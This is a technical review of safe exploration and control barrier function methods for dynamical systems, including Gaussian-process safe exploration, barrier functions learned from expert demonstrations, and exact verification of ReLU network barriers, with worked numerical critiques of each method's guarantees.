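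The exploration proof assumes that the system can reach any state in the region to take a measurement. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) later criticised this method for relying on a grid and on manual resets at every time step. The method therefore only partly solves the problem of lasting consequences, because the system can always return to the goal but may not be able to reach the most informative state by itself.

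They tested a practical version, without the exploration guarantee, on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a small neural network as the policy. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the region certified as safe had grown considerably and was still inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

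The pendulum experiment, like the Mars experiment, used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value. The paper describes this as a high-probability check at each state separately, rather than at all states together. The certified region could be compared with the true region only because the simulator's exact dynamics were known. With a real pendulum, there would have been no way to check the certified region before using it.

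### What counts as safe

Several 2026 papers try to make such methods less restrictive, but not all of them define "safe" the same way. Wendl and colleagues assign a cost to every state and action and require the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of requirement.

A limit on expected cost permits occasional bad runs. A policy that has a cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest has an expected cost of 1, so it satisfies a budget of 1. Vignola and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't limit the cost of every run. Their "high probability" is the probability that learning produces policies with an acceptable average cost, not the probability that a given run is harmless. In one of their experiments, the cost was the kinetic energy that a model car lost in collisions,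 so any budget above zero can allow some collisions.

Two other papers apply the constraint to every state the system visits. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far safe exploration can ever get. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, address industrial processes for which engineers have only a linear approximation.

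| Method | Known in advance | What the guarantee limits | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that meets the budget under every plausible model | Expected cost of each run | Simulated benchmarks and real hardware |
| Vignola and colleagues | A norm bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every model it allows | Expected cost of each run | Simulations and a real model car |
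| Yang and colleagues | A set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and a Lipschitz constant | Every state, with no allowance for failure | Simulated control tasks |
| Tonini and colleagues | A linear model, a stabilising controller and valid error bounds | Every state, with high probability and only under the full safety condition | Two simulated systems |

These methods also still rely on resets. The first two learn in separate episodes, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that resetting between episodes is hard in practice. Yang and colleagues assume that a run can start from any state but can't stop early to avoid a violation.

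### Allowing for every plausible model

If the dynamics are uncertain, a policy has to be safe under every model consistent with the data. There are usually infinitely many such models, and finding the worst one is generally intractable, so the papers replace this search in different ways.

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain and uses this penalised cost to decide when to hand control to the cautious policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost the cautious policy would incur if it took over after that action. If the total is below d, the learner may act. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

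For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the learner may take an action if the cautious policy would incur an estimated maximum of 5 afterward, but not if that estimate is 6.5. (This ignores discounting, which gives later costs less weight.) Unlike SafeMDP, SOOPER doesn't require a path back to earlier states, only that the cautious policy can finish the run within the remaining budget.

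The learner trains in a simulated version of the task that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. At that point, the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn. This encourages the learner to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove a limit on the total performance lost during learning, and report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods they compared it with.

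The penalty in the safety proof is very large, though. For a system with four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, β = 5, a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by 14,850. A single step with an uncertainty of 0.01 then adds about 149 to the estimated cost, even though the true discounted cost of the whole run can't exceed 100. The formula as written would keep the system safe, but the cautious policy would remain in control until the model was extremely accurate.

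Vignola and colleagues avoid the penalty by sampling complete models from a Gaussian process. A policy must meet a slightly tighter budget under every sampled model. If at least one sample is close enough to the true dynamics everywhere, the policy also meets the original budget on the real system.

For n state variables, the number of samples sufficient for this with probability 1 − δ is roughly

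ln(1/δ)·exp(n·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where B is the norm bound, ζ is how close a sample must be to the true dynamics, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ(ζ) were zero, two state variables and δ = 1% would require about 250 samples for B = 2, and about 330 billion for B = 5.

The required closeness makes this worse. Suppose the system has two state variables, a run has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise level is 0.1, and the initial safe policy stays 10 units below the budget. A sample must then match the true dynamics to within 0.00007 at every state and action. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and observe that far fewer samples are enough in practice. But with fewer samples, the guarantee that one of them is close to the true dynamics no longer holds.

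In simulations with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their method met the budget throughout training in all five runs of each task. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks, so considering several models helped. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around an obstacle, with control decisions 60 times per second. There they replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, and first trained them on recorded drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit.

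To explore, they choose the policy with the highest reward among those that pass through states and actions with at least a certain total uncertainty. This is simpler than adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward, because the bonus needs careful tuning. If the best policy already provides enough information, the uncertainty requirement has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy can reach the required total.

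### How far exploration can get

Yang and colleagues represent uncertainty as a set of possible next states for each state and action, without probabilities. They call a set of state-action pairs a *feasible zone* if every state in it satisfies the constraint and every possible next state also appears in it with at least one permitted action. A more accurate model allows a larger feasible zone, which allows measurements in more places, and these improve the model further.

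Suppose an engineer wants to test the braking car from 20 m/s on a 60 m track. She knows that it decelerates at between 3 and 7 m/s², and that this rate changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Stopping from 20 m/s could take 20²/(2·3) = 66.7 m, so she can't safely test that speed yet. Stopping from 10 m/s takes at most 16.7 m, so she tests that first and measures a steady 5 m/s². The deceleration must therefore be at least 4 m/s² at all speeds up to 20 m/s, so stopping from 20 m/s takes at most 50 m and she can test it safely.

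She learns more about higher speeds from that test, and she can continue in the same way. The safe test speed approaches 24.5 m/s, the speed at which a car braking at 5 m/s² needs the whole track to stop. Eventually, no permitted test would give her enough information to allow a faster one. Yang and colleagues call this point an equilibrium between the feasible zone and the model.

Their algorithm, called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and the least uncertain model for the current zone. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less certain, and both converge to the equilibrium. Extracting everything the data imply about the model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a faster test that may miss some transitions the data rule out. In simulated control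 tasks, this version expanded its zones without violations and reached equilibrium within a few rounds.

This answers a question that earlier Gaussian-process methods answered only relative to a chosen accuracy or Lyapunov function. However, the equilibrium is the limit of what exploration can achieve from a given starting point. If the initial sets of possible next states exclude the true next state, or the Lipschitz constant is too small, the calculation may certify unsafe actions.

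### When the safety condition has slack

A controller that has to choose an action several times per second also needs a way to proceed when no action passes its safety check. SOOPER can switch to its cautious policy. Tonini and colleagues instead allow the controller to violate the safety condition, but with a penalty.

They combine a known linear model with a Gaussian process that learns what it leaves out. At each step, an optimiser looks for the action closest to that of a standard linear controller, subject to

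predicted rate of change of V + β·σ·‖∇V‖ + λ·V ≤ s.

The second term allows for model error, where ‖∇V‖ measures how steeply V changes. The constant λ sets how quickly V should fall. The slack variable s is zero or positive, and the objective includes a penalty of ρ for each unit of s.

If the model's error bound is valid, the true rate of change of V is at most s − λV. What this implies depends on the size of s. Suppose λV is 1 per second:

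- With s = 0, V falls by at least 1 per second, as intended.
- With s = 0.4, V still falls by at least 0.6 per second, so the system stays in the region but may approach the goal more slowly.
- With s = 1.5, V may rise by 0.5 per second, and nothing in the condition prevents the system from leaving the region.

Tonini and colleagues write that the solution keeps the next state in the certified set "almost surely", but their theorem defines this set with the slack s equal to zero, so the theorem doesn't support the claim when the slack is positive.

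Even when an action with s = 0 exists, the optimiser may not choose it. Suppose changing the input by one unit from the linear controller's value would remove a shortfall of 1 in the safety condition. The optimiser picks the change Δ that minimises Δ² + ρ(1 − Δ), which is Δ = ρ/2. With ρ = 1, it changes the input by only half a unit and leaves a slack of 0.5. It satisfies the full condition only if ρ is at least 2. Engineers therefore have to choose a large enough ρ and should record the slack during operation. If the slack exceeds λV, another safeguard has to take over.

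The proof has another gap, similar to the one the return test closes in SafeMDP. The certified set contains every state from which some action lowers V. That action leads to a state with a lower V, but the new state may have no action that lowers V further. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every grid point in the region V ≤ c.

### When the error band is wrong

Tonini and colleagues also measured how often the model's 95% intervals contained the true value, which many papers on safe exploration leave out. On a simulated system with two state variables, the certified set grew by about 28% over twelve rounds, with no violations. But in the first three rounds, the intervals contained the true value at only 37% of test points. From the fourth round on, they contained it at every test point.

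The lack of violations in those early rounds is therefore weak evidence for the certificate. The system may have stayed safe because it never entered regions where the band was wrong, or because the linear controller already kept it stable there. Tonini and colleagues warn that overconfident models can make the certified set too large, and recommend checking coverage regularly and widening the band where necessary.

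Accurate average predictions don't rule out this problem. In a separate comparison on the same system, a model with the common bell-shaped kernel explained 91% of the variation in the unknown part of the dynamics, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 34% of the time. A quadratic kernel reached 100% because the unknown part was quadratic, which engineers working on a real process wouldn't know in advance.

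Speeding up the model can also make its error band less reliable. The time to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, with a control decision due every second, the exact model took 66.5 seconds. A sparse version, which summarises the data with 20 representative points, took 0.028 seconds. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.5% of the time for the second tank. On the two-variable system, the intervals from a sparse model with 20 points contained the true value only 5% of the time, compared with 90% for the exact model.

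Over about 2,000 simulated seconds, the method kept all three water levels between 45% and 87%. Without the safety layer, one level briefly fell to 44.8%. The difference is small, and the tests didn't include a real plant, where leaks or sensor faults could cause errors unlike those in the simulation.

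## Fitting a control barrier function to trajectories

Many machines have a long record of safe operation, such as a car maker's test drives. An engineer who also knows the machine's dynamics and its constraint may not need to explore. She lacks only the invariant region, and she can look for it by fitting a control barrier function h to the record. Robey and colleagues proved that the fitted h is a valid barrier function if it passes certain checks, which compare how steep h is with how closely the recorded states are spaced. They believe this was the first result of its kind.

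### Why a safe/unsafe classifier is not enough

A barrier function h must separate safe states from unsafe ones and also satisfy the barrier inequality, which requires that at every state some permitted action keeps h from falling faster than α(h). It is simpler to train a classifier on states labeled safe or unsafe and use its score as h, but this training fits only the sign of h, so the score may not satisfy the inequality.

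Suppose the car that brakes at 5 m/s² never exceeds 20 m/s. A cautious classifier accepts a state if the gap is at least 40 m, so h = gap − 40. Every state it accepts is in the safe set. But h changes at the rate −v whatever the driver does. When the gap is exactly 40 m and the car is moving, h is zero and falling, and no action can keep it from becoming negative. A safety filter built on this h would therefore have no action to choose, even though the car can still stop in time.

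A small error in the other direction also breaks the inequality. Suppose the classifier places the boundary at a gap of v²/11 instead of v²/10. At 20 m/s, it wrongly accepts only the gaps between 36.4 and 40 m. Yet the inequality fails at every point of the boundary where the car is moving, because h falls at a rate of v/11 even under full braking.

Robey and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which separates safe from unsafe states with a support vector machine, because its training does not ensure that the inequality holds even at the recorded states.

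### Fitting h with three margins

Their own method starts from pairs of states and actions (xᵢ, uᵢ) recorded while an expert operated the system safely. The pairs don't have to come from consecutive moments. The fit has three steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each expert state. Together, the balls form the *covered region*, which must lie inside the constraint set. If the expert came very close to an obstacle, the engineer has to use a smaller ε or leave out that state.
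2. Surround the covered region with a thin layer and label it unsafe. Sample the layer densely enough that every point in it is within ε̄ of a sample. A computer can generate these samples, because they need no actions.
3. Find the smoothest function h that meets three requirements:
   - h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at the expert states, except those close to the layer.
   - h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the layer samples.
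   - q(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≥ γ_dyn at all expert states, where q(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)).

The quantity q measures how much room an action leaves in the barrier inequality, which holds whenever q is at least zero. The three γs are positive margins that the engineer chooses.

Expert states close to the layer are exempt from the first requirement because h can only fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe over some distance. If the slope of h is at most L_h, that distance is at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h. The exempt states still have to meet the requirement on q.

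If α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, this is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. For a neural network with weights θ, Robey and colleagues instead minimise the loss

‖θ‖² + λₛ Σ[γ_safe − h(xᵢ)]₊ + λᵤ Σ[h(xᵢ) + γ_unsafe]₊ + λ_d Σ[γ_dyn − q(xᵢ, uᵢ)]₊.

Here [z]₊ is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so a requirement adds to the loss only where h violates it. The λs set the relative importance of the three requirements. Without the last sum, this would be an ordinary classifier with margins. Training can leave small violations if removing them would require larger weights, so the engineer has to check the requirements afterwards.

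### What the expert should demonstrate

Because of the requirement on q, recordings of the expert recovering from near the edge of the safe region help more than recordings of uneventful cruising. When the expert steers away from the edge, the system moves in a direction that increases h, so q is large even if h is not steep.

Using the expert's own action can also rule out a valid h. For the car, h = gap − v²/10 is valid. Suppose the expert is driving at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m and brakes gently, at 2 m/s². Then h is 10 and falls at 12 per second. If α(h) is h per second, q is −2 and the fit rejects this h. Full braking would have kept h constant and given q = 10.

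Lindemann, Hu and colleagues note in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* that the best permitted action can often be computed with a simple formula and used in place of the expert's action in the fit. The demonstrations are still useful because they indicate that a safe action exists.

The same paper extends the method to systems whose state sometimes jumps, as a walking robot's does when its foot hits the ground. For these systems, it also requires h to be positive, with a margin, immediately after each jump. In a simulation, a filter based on the learned h enabled a two-legged walker with four state variables to walk down a ramp from a starting state where it failed without control.

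### What the margins prove

Let L_h and L_q be the fastest rates at which h and q can change near a given sample. The theorem by Robey and colleagues requires

- ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h at the expert states that are not exempt,
- ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h at the layer samples, and
- ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q at all expert states.

The condition on L_q guarantees that at every state x in the covered region, at least one action satisfies the barrier inequality. Some expert state xᵢ lies within ε of x, and q is at least γ_dyn at xᵢ under the expert's action uᵢ. If uᵢ is held fixed, q can fall by at most L_q·ε between xᵢ and x, which is no more than γ_dyn. So q is still at least zero at x, and uᵢ satisfies the barrier inequality there even if the expert never visited x. The safety filter may choose a different action that also satisfies the inequality.

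The same reasoning shows that h is negative throughout the layer and non-negative on the balls around the non-exempt expert states. The certified set is the part of the covered region where h is non-negative. A system that starts in this set can't leave the covered region, because it would first have to reach a state where h is negative, and the filter prevents that. Beyond the layer, h may be positive by accident, so a positive value there doesn't certify that a state is safe.

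The balls must lie inside the constraint set, but they need not lie entirely inside the safe set. If the expert drove at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, a ball of radius 1 around that state also contains the state with a speed of 21 m/s and the same gap. The car needs 44.1 m to stop from there, so no action can keep it from eventually breaking the constraint, and any h that passes the checks must be negative at that state.

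Only denser data or a smoother h makes the conditions easier to meet. Choosing larger margins doesn't help. If α is linear, doubling h doubles L_h and L_q as well as the margins, so the permitted spacing stays the same.

### The conditions in numbers

Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a small system with two coordinates. Each has its own input and moves according to

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁,

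with the same equation for x₂. Neither coordinate may exceed 1.

The expert followed three circles around the origin, with 80 recorded points on each and radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. It also made short runs towards these circles from radii of 0.47 and 0.13. The layer samples were on circles with radii 0.5 and 0.1. The fitted h was a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves with random frequencies. The samples were meant to form nets with ε = 0.01666 and ε̄ = 0.0333, which leads to the following limits.

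| Where the condition applies | Margin | Spacing | Limit on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert states on the three circles | γ_safe = 0.1 | 0.01666 | L_h at most about 6 |
| Layer samples | γ_unsafe = 0.3 | 0.0333 | L_h below about 9 |
| All expert states | γ_dyn = 0.01 | 0.01666 | L_q at most about 0.6 |

The limits on L_h are easy to meet. Between the outermost of the three circles and the layer, h has to fall by 0.4 over a distance of 0.167, an average slope of 2.4. Without the exemption, h would also have to be 0.1 at the expert states with a radius of 0.47, and its slope between there and the layer would have to be about 12, which breaks both limits.

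The limit of 0.6 on L_q is much tighter. In this example α(h) = h, so q contains h itself, whose slope is about 2.4 on the way to the layer. For L_q to stay below 0.6 there, the rest of q would have to cancel most of that slope. But the limit is 0.6 only at a sample where q is exactly 0.01. Where q is 0.05, a slope of 3 is acceptable. The paper's check accounts for this by using the actual values of h and q at each sample instead of the margins. According to the paper, every sample passes.

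The check is not quite a proof, because it needs a local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, and Robey and colleagues used the gradient at the centre instead. Suppose h has a slope of 5.5 at a sample, and the slope increases by 50 per unit of distance. It then reaches 6.3 at the edge of the ball, above the limit of 6, and a check at the centre would miss this. The error is probably slight for a smooth function and such small balls. The paper also derives a rigorous bound for sums of cosine waves, but the reported check doesn't use it.

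The spacing is slightly too coarse as well. Neighbouring points on the middle circle are 0.024 apart, and the circles are 0.033 apart. If the points on neighbouring circles line up, some states between them are almost 0.021 from the nearest expert state, so balls of radius 0.01666 leave gaps. Increasing ε to 0.021 would close the gaps but lower the limits from 6 and 0.6 to about 4.8 and 0.48.

The certified set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. With a filter based on the learned h, the system followed a circle of radius 0.3, as the expert had. It also returned to the ring from starting points outside it, even some well beyond the covered region. Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that the smoothness conditions help h generalise.

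This system is unusually easy to control, though. Each coordinate has its own input, with no stated limit, so the system can move in any direction from any state. The safe set is therefore the whole constraint set, and the expert data came from a safety filter that used a simple hand-written barrier function. The example tests the arithmetic of the theorem, but not whether the method can find an unknown invariant region.

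It also shows that the method can mark safe states as unsafe. The centre of the ring is safe, but the layer samples at radius 0.1 mark it as unsafe. Robey and colleagues suggest leaving out such samples wherever the certified set encloses a harmless area. The system can't get from the centre to a violation without crossing the ring, and once it is in the ring, the filter keeps it there.

### The aircraft test and Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

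A harder test involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state had six variables: two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. Both speed and turn rate were limited. Robey and colleagues collected two sets of demonstrations. In one, an automatic controller with a known barrier function flew the aircraft from 400 random starting states. In the other, people steered both aircraft in a web-based simulator. The researchers then fit a separate h to each set, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

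In the tests, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, so they would have collided without a filter. Both learned functions kept them apart from every starting position. The learned functions were more cautious than the known barrier function, which let the aircraft pass closer together.

Robey and colleagues write that their experiments validate the system's safety. But the experiments covered only a few symmetric encounters, and the paper doesn't report checking the theorem's conditions for either network.

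Checking them would have been difficult, partly because it requires upper bounds on L_h and L_q for a neural network. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. One upper bound that is easy to compute is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For three layers that can each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the bound is 27. The true constant may be much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the one that the next layer stretches most. If the true constant is 3, using 27 makes the required ε nine times smaller, which in six dimensions means about 530,000 times as many samples.

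A method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives much tighter bounds on L_h. But q contains the gradient of h, so a bound on L_q also needs a limit on how quickly that gradient changes. For this, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except measuring slopes at sampled points after training. The steepest slope found in this way is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so it can't complete the proof. (Verification programs that examine the network exactly can avoid this problem.)

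The data spacing would also have been a problem. The aircraft experiment used γ_dyn = 0.05, so even if L_q were only 1, every state in the covered region would have to lie within 0.05 of an expert state. In six dimensions, that quickly takes millions of points.

### What the engineer still supplies

The demonstrations replace only the search for the invariant region. The engineer still needs an accurate model of the dynamics f₀ and g to calculate q.

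She also has to know the constraint set well enough to be sure that every ball lies inside it. An expert who drives 10 cm from a wall shows that this position is free, but does not show whether a position 15 cm closer is free. If the constraint is unknown, inverse constraint learning can estimate it from the demonstrations, but errors in that estimate carry over to h.

Finally, she chooses ε, the margins, α and the type of function. These choices affect one another, because she can't calculate L_h and L_q until she has fitted h. Robey and colleagues recommend repeatedly fitting h, calculating the constants and adjusting the settings until the conditions hold. This repetition is harmless because it happens on a computer, whereas SafeOpt's constants have to be right before the first trial on the machine.

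### Uncertain dynamics and state estimates

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow for errors in both the model and the state. The engineer supplies an approximate model and a limit Δ on the error in the velocity it predicts. She also supplies an estimator, which calculates the state from measurements such as camera images, and a limit Δ_X on its error. At the estimated state x, an action u now has to satisfy

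q(x, u) − ‖∇h(x)‖·Δ − C·Δ_X ≥ 0,

where q comes from the approximate model. The term with Δ covers the model error, because a velocity error of Δ changes the rate of h by at most ‖∇h(x)‖·Δ. The term with Δ_X covers the estimation error. C limits how quickly the rest of the expression changes with the state, so the expression can be at most C·Δ_X lower at the true state than at the estimated one.

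Suppose the car's position and speed are known exactly, but the model's predicted rates of change of gap and speed, taken together as a vector, can be wrong by up to 0.5. At 20 m/s, the gradient of h = gap − v²/10 has a length of about 4.1. Full braking at the edge of the set gives q = 0, and subtracting 4.1 × 0.5 leaves about −2.1, so this h no longer works. With h = gap − v²/8, full braking at the edge gives q = 5 and the correction is about 2.5, so the condition holds at this speed. The car then has to keep a gap of 50 m instead of 40 m.

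The theorem again uses three margins, but for the condition on q, the spacing is the distance between measurements rather than between states. With a camera, the engineer therefore needs to know how much the image can change when the car moves a given distance. This is demanding because the theorem treats the relation between states and images as unknown. The theorem also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state, which is false if two places look identical to the camera.

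Sampling around an irregular region is difficult, so in practice Lindemann and colleagues replace the sampled layer with the outermost expert states, which they relabel as unsafe. To find these states, they list the k nearest neighbours of every expert state and count how many of these lists each state appears on. States near the edge of the data usually appear on few lists.

They applied the method to lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The training data came from an expert, a conventional controller that knew the car's exact state and drove it through a left turn. With k = 200, they set the threshold so that 40% of the expert's states counted as boundary points. By relabelling these states, they deliberately gave up part of the region that the expert had shown to be safe.

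Their algorithm accepts h once the conditions are "satisfactorily" met, and they acknowledge that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. The theorem doesn't cover an h that meets only some of them. Their method, ROCBF, is the one that did so badly on the car and the quadrotor in Yang and Sibai's comparison.

### Learning the set from single steps

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns both the safe set and its barrier function without a model of the dynamics or an expert. The data are single steps, each consisting of a state x, an action and the next state x⁺. The same state can appear with several actions, and some steps may end outside the constraint set. The engineer has to know the constraint set and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the next state can change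 when the state and action change.

They write the barrier function as W, which is negative or zero on the safe set. In the notation used here, h = −W.

With two state variables, the method connects neighbouring sampled states to form triangles (tetrahedra in three dimensions, and *simplices* in general). It chooses a value of h at each corner and lets h vary linearly across each triangle, so the graph of h is a surface made of flat pieces. A neural network with ReLU activations, which are made of two straight pieces, can represent the same functions. But choosing the corner values directly allows an optimiser to enforce the safety conditions strictly, whereas the loss used by Robey and colleagues only penalises violations.

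At every corner x of a triangle, one of the tested actions has to satisfy

h(x⁺) > γ·h(x) + b·L·c.

Here b is the steepest slope of h, and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, including the difference between their actions. The number γ is zero or positive and can differ between triangles. Where h is positive, a small γ makes the condition easiest to meet. Where h is negative, a large γ makes the right side very negative, so almost any next state meets the condition. This leniency is reasonable because the guarantee covers only systems that start inside the safe set.

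The correction b·L·c extends the condition from the corners to the rest of the triangle. A state inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. Its action can be the same weighted average of the corners' actions, which is permitted if the permitted actions form a convex set. This state and action are within c of those at each corner, so the next state is within L·c of each corner's next state. The value of h at the next state is then at most b·L·c below its value at any corner's next state, and so at most that far below the weighted average of those values. The correction makes up for this difference, so h at the next state is greater than γ times h at the original state. If h starts nonnegative, it therefore stays nonnegative.

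### How much the correction costs

At a corner where h is zero, the condition requires the next value of h to exceed b·L·c. Since h changes by at most b per unit of distance, the next state must be more than L·c inside the set. The method can therefore certify a set only if the system can move more than L·c inwards from the set's edge in one step. A parked car that can't reverse, for example, ends every step where it started, so it fails the condition at the edge of any set. Strong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

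In the nonlinear example, L is 4.05 and the samples are 0.02 apart. The largest distance across a triangle is about 0.028, so the system has to move inwards by about 0.115 in a region 2 units wide. The true constant, calculated from the system's equations, is about 4.03, so 4.05 is almost exact. An engineer without the equations might use 16 to be cautious, which would increase the required distance to 0.45. Reducing it to 0.115 again would take about 16 times as many samples.

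Unlike a uniform ε-net, this method uses a separate c for each triangle, so it needs dense data only where the condition is hard to meet. Strong and colleagues tested this by starting with a coarse grid and adding points where the condition failed, then later along the edge of the set. The resulting set came close to the largest possible one, but the test showed no saving, since it took 453 steps and their uniform grid for the same system took 441.

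The correction can miss steps that leave the sampled region. Because h is defined to be negative outside the region, it can drop abruptly at the edge, and b doesn't include this drop. Suppose the region is the interval from −1 to 1, L is 4, and neighbouring samples at 0 and 0.02 both lead to 0.99. The unsampled state 0.01 could then lead to 1.03, outside the region. But if every sampled step ends inside the region, a constant positive h satisfies the condition at every corner with b = 0, so the method would certify the whole interval.

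The theorem excludes this case by requiring h to be negative at every state that leads outside the region, but the algorithm can enforce this only at the sampled states. An engineer could close this gap by treating a step as safe only if it ends at least L·c inside the region.

### Results in two dimensions

Finding h and γ together is not a convex problem, because the condition contains their product. Strong and colleagues replace the product with a convex upper bound, solve the resulting problem, and repeat from the new solution. The algorithm first reduces all violations of the condition to zero and then enlarges the safe set. Once the set is valid, each round keeps it valid and never worsens the objective, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

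They tested the method on three systems with two state variables.

| System | Recorded steps | Rounds to a valid set | Further rounds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 | 9,966 | Compared with the largest possible safe set |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 | 66 | Larger than the set from a simple Lyapunov function |
| Linear, one input | 9,261 | 10 | 13 | Close in area to the largest possible safe set |

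Only the last system involved choosing actions, and it was linear. For the nonlinear system, the reference was the largest disc around the origin that the Lyapunov function x₁² + x₂² could certify. Such a disc can be much smaller than the true safe set, so improving on it is encouraging but not a strong test.

A round usually took 1 to 110 seconds, depending on the amount of data. Larger systems would take longer, and building the triangles becomes difficult. Strong and colleagues report that the usual triangulation method becomes hard to compute beyond six dimensions, although recent methods can handle up to 17.

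The guarantee has no failure probability, but it requires exact measurements of every next state and an L that is valid for the whole sampled region. Strong and colleagues consider the requirement on L reasonable because many methods can estimate L from data. But if the estimate is too low, the method can certify an unsafe set without any recorded step contradicting it.

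## Checking a learned barrier before use

Robey and colleagues fitted a neural network to their aircraft data but did not show that the network was a valid barrier function. A low training loss is not enough to show this, because the loss measures violations only at the training samples.

Suppose that every training state for the braking car has a whole-number speed, and that the network learns

h = gap − v²/10 + 0.1·sin²(πv).

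At whole-number speeds, the last term and its slope are both zero, so the network has the same value, gradient and loss at every sample as the valid function gap − v²/10. But it is wrong between the samples. At 19.5 m/s, it accepts gaps up to 10 cm too short for the car to stop. At 19.25 m/s, on the boundary h = 0, its value falls by 1.6 m per second even under full braking.

In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) warn that the barrier inequality may fail almost everywhere even when the loss is zero. They trained a network on 100,000 fixed states of an inverted pendulum, then found violations when they tested it on a denser set of states.

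A checker has to establish two things for all states:

- Every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint, so the certified set lies inside the constraint set.
- At every boundary state, where h = 0, some permitted action keeps the system in the set.

Checking the second condition on the boundary is enough to show that the system can stay in the set, because it can't leave without crossing the boundary. Neither condition sets a minimum size for the set, so a function that is negative everywhere passes both, even though it certifies no states as safe. Some checkers therefore also require the set to contain a given group of starting states.

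### Exact verification of ReLU networks

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that hold if and only if h is valid. The method applies to ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive. The states that switch on the same neurons form an *activation region*. Within one region, h is a linear function w·x + b, so its gradient is the constant w and its boundary is flat. The checker can calculate w directly from the network's weights and needs no Lipschitz constant for h.

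The method has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, calculate bounds on h over each box, and keep the boxes where h could be zero.
2. In these boxes, list the possible combinations of active neurons, and use linear programs to discard the regions that the boundary doesn't cross.
3. In each remaining region, search the boundary for a state that breaks the constraint or from which every permitted action lowers h.

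For the part of step 3 that concerns actions, the checker computes

min over x of max over u of w·(f₀(x) + g(x)u),

where x ranges over the region's piece of the boundary and u over the permitted actions. The piece passes if the result is at least zero. With linear dynamics, a constant g and no limits on the actions, this is a linear program. In general it is a nonlinear problem and harder to solve reliably.

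Taking the maximum over u avoids rejecting a good h because of a bad controller. Some earlier checkers tested whether one particular controller satisfied the barrier inequality. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with a drone that must avoid a tree. At one state close to the boundary, the controller used in training made h fall at 1.30 per second, so h failed the older check. Without any steering, h would have risen slightly. A safety filter could have corrected the controller there, and their method accepted this h.

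### Where the flat pieces meet

The flat pieces meet at creases, which later work calls *hinges*. All the pieces can pass while a hinge fails. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues show this with the system

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

and the candidate h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose certified set is a diamond. There is no limit on u. On each of the four sides, u can push the system inwards as hard as necessary, so every side passes.

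At the diamond's top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right edge requires u ≤ −5 and the left edge requires u ≥ 5. No action satisfies both. Whatever u is, x₂ rises at 5 per second there, so the system leaves the diamond. Testing random boundary states would almost certainly miss this, because states just to the left and right of the corner pass.

At a hinge, the checker looks for an action that keeps the system in one of the adjoining regions without lowering h there. If no such action exists, h is invalid.

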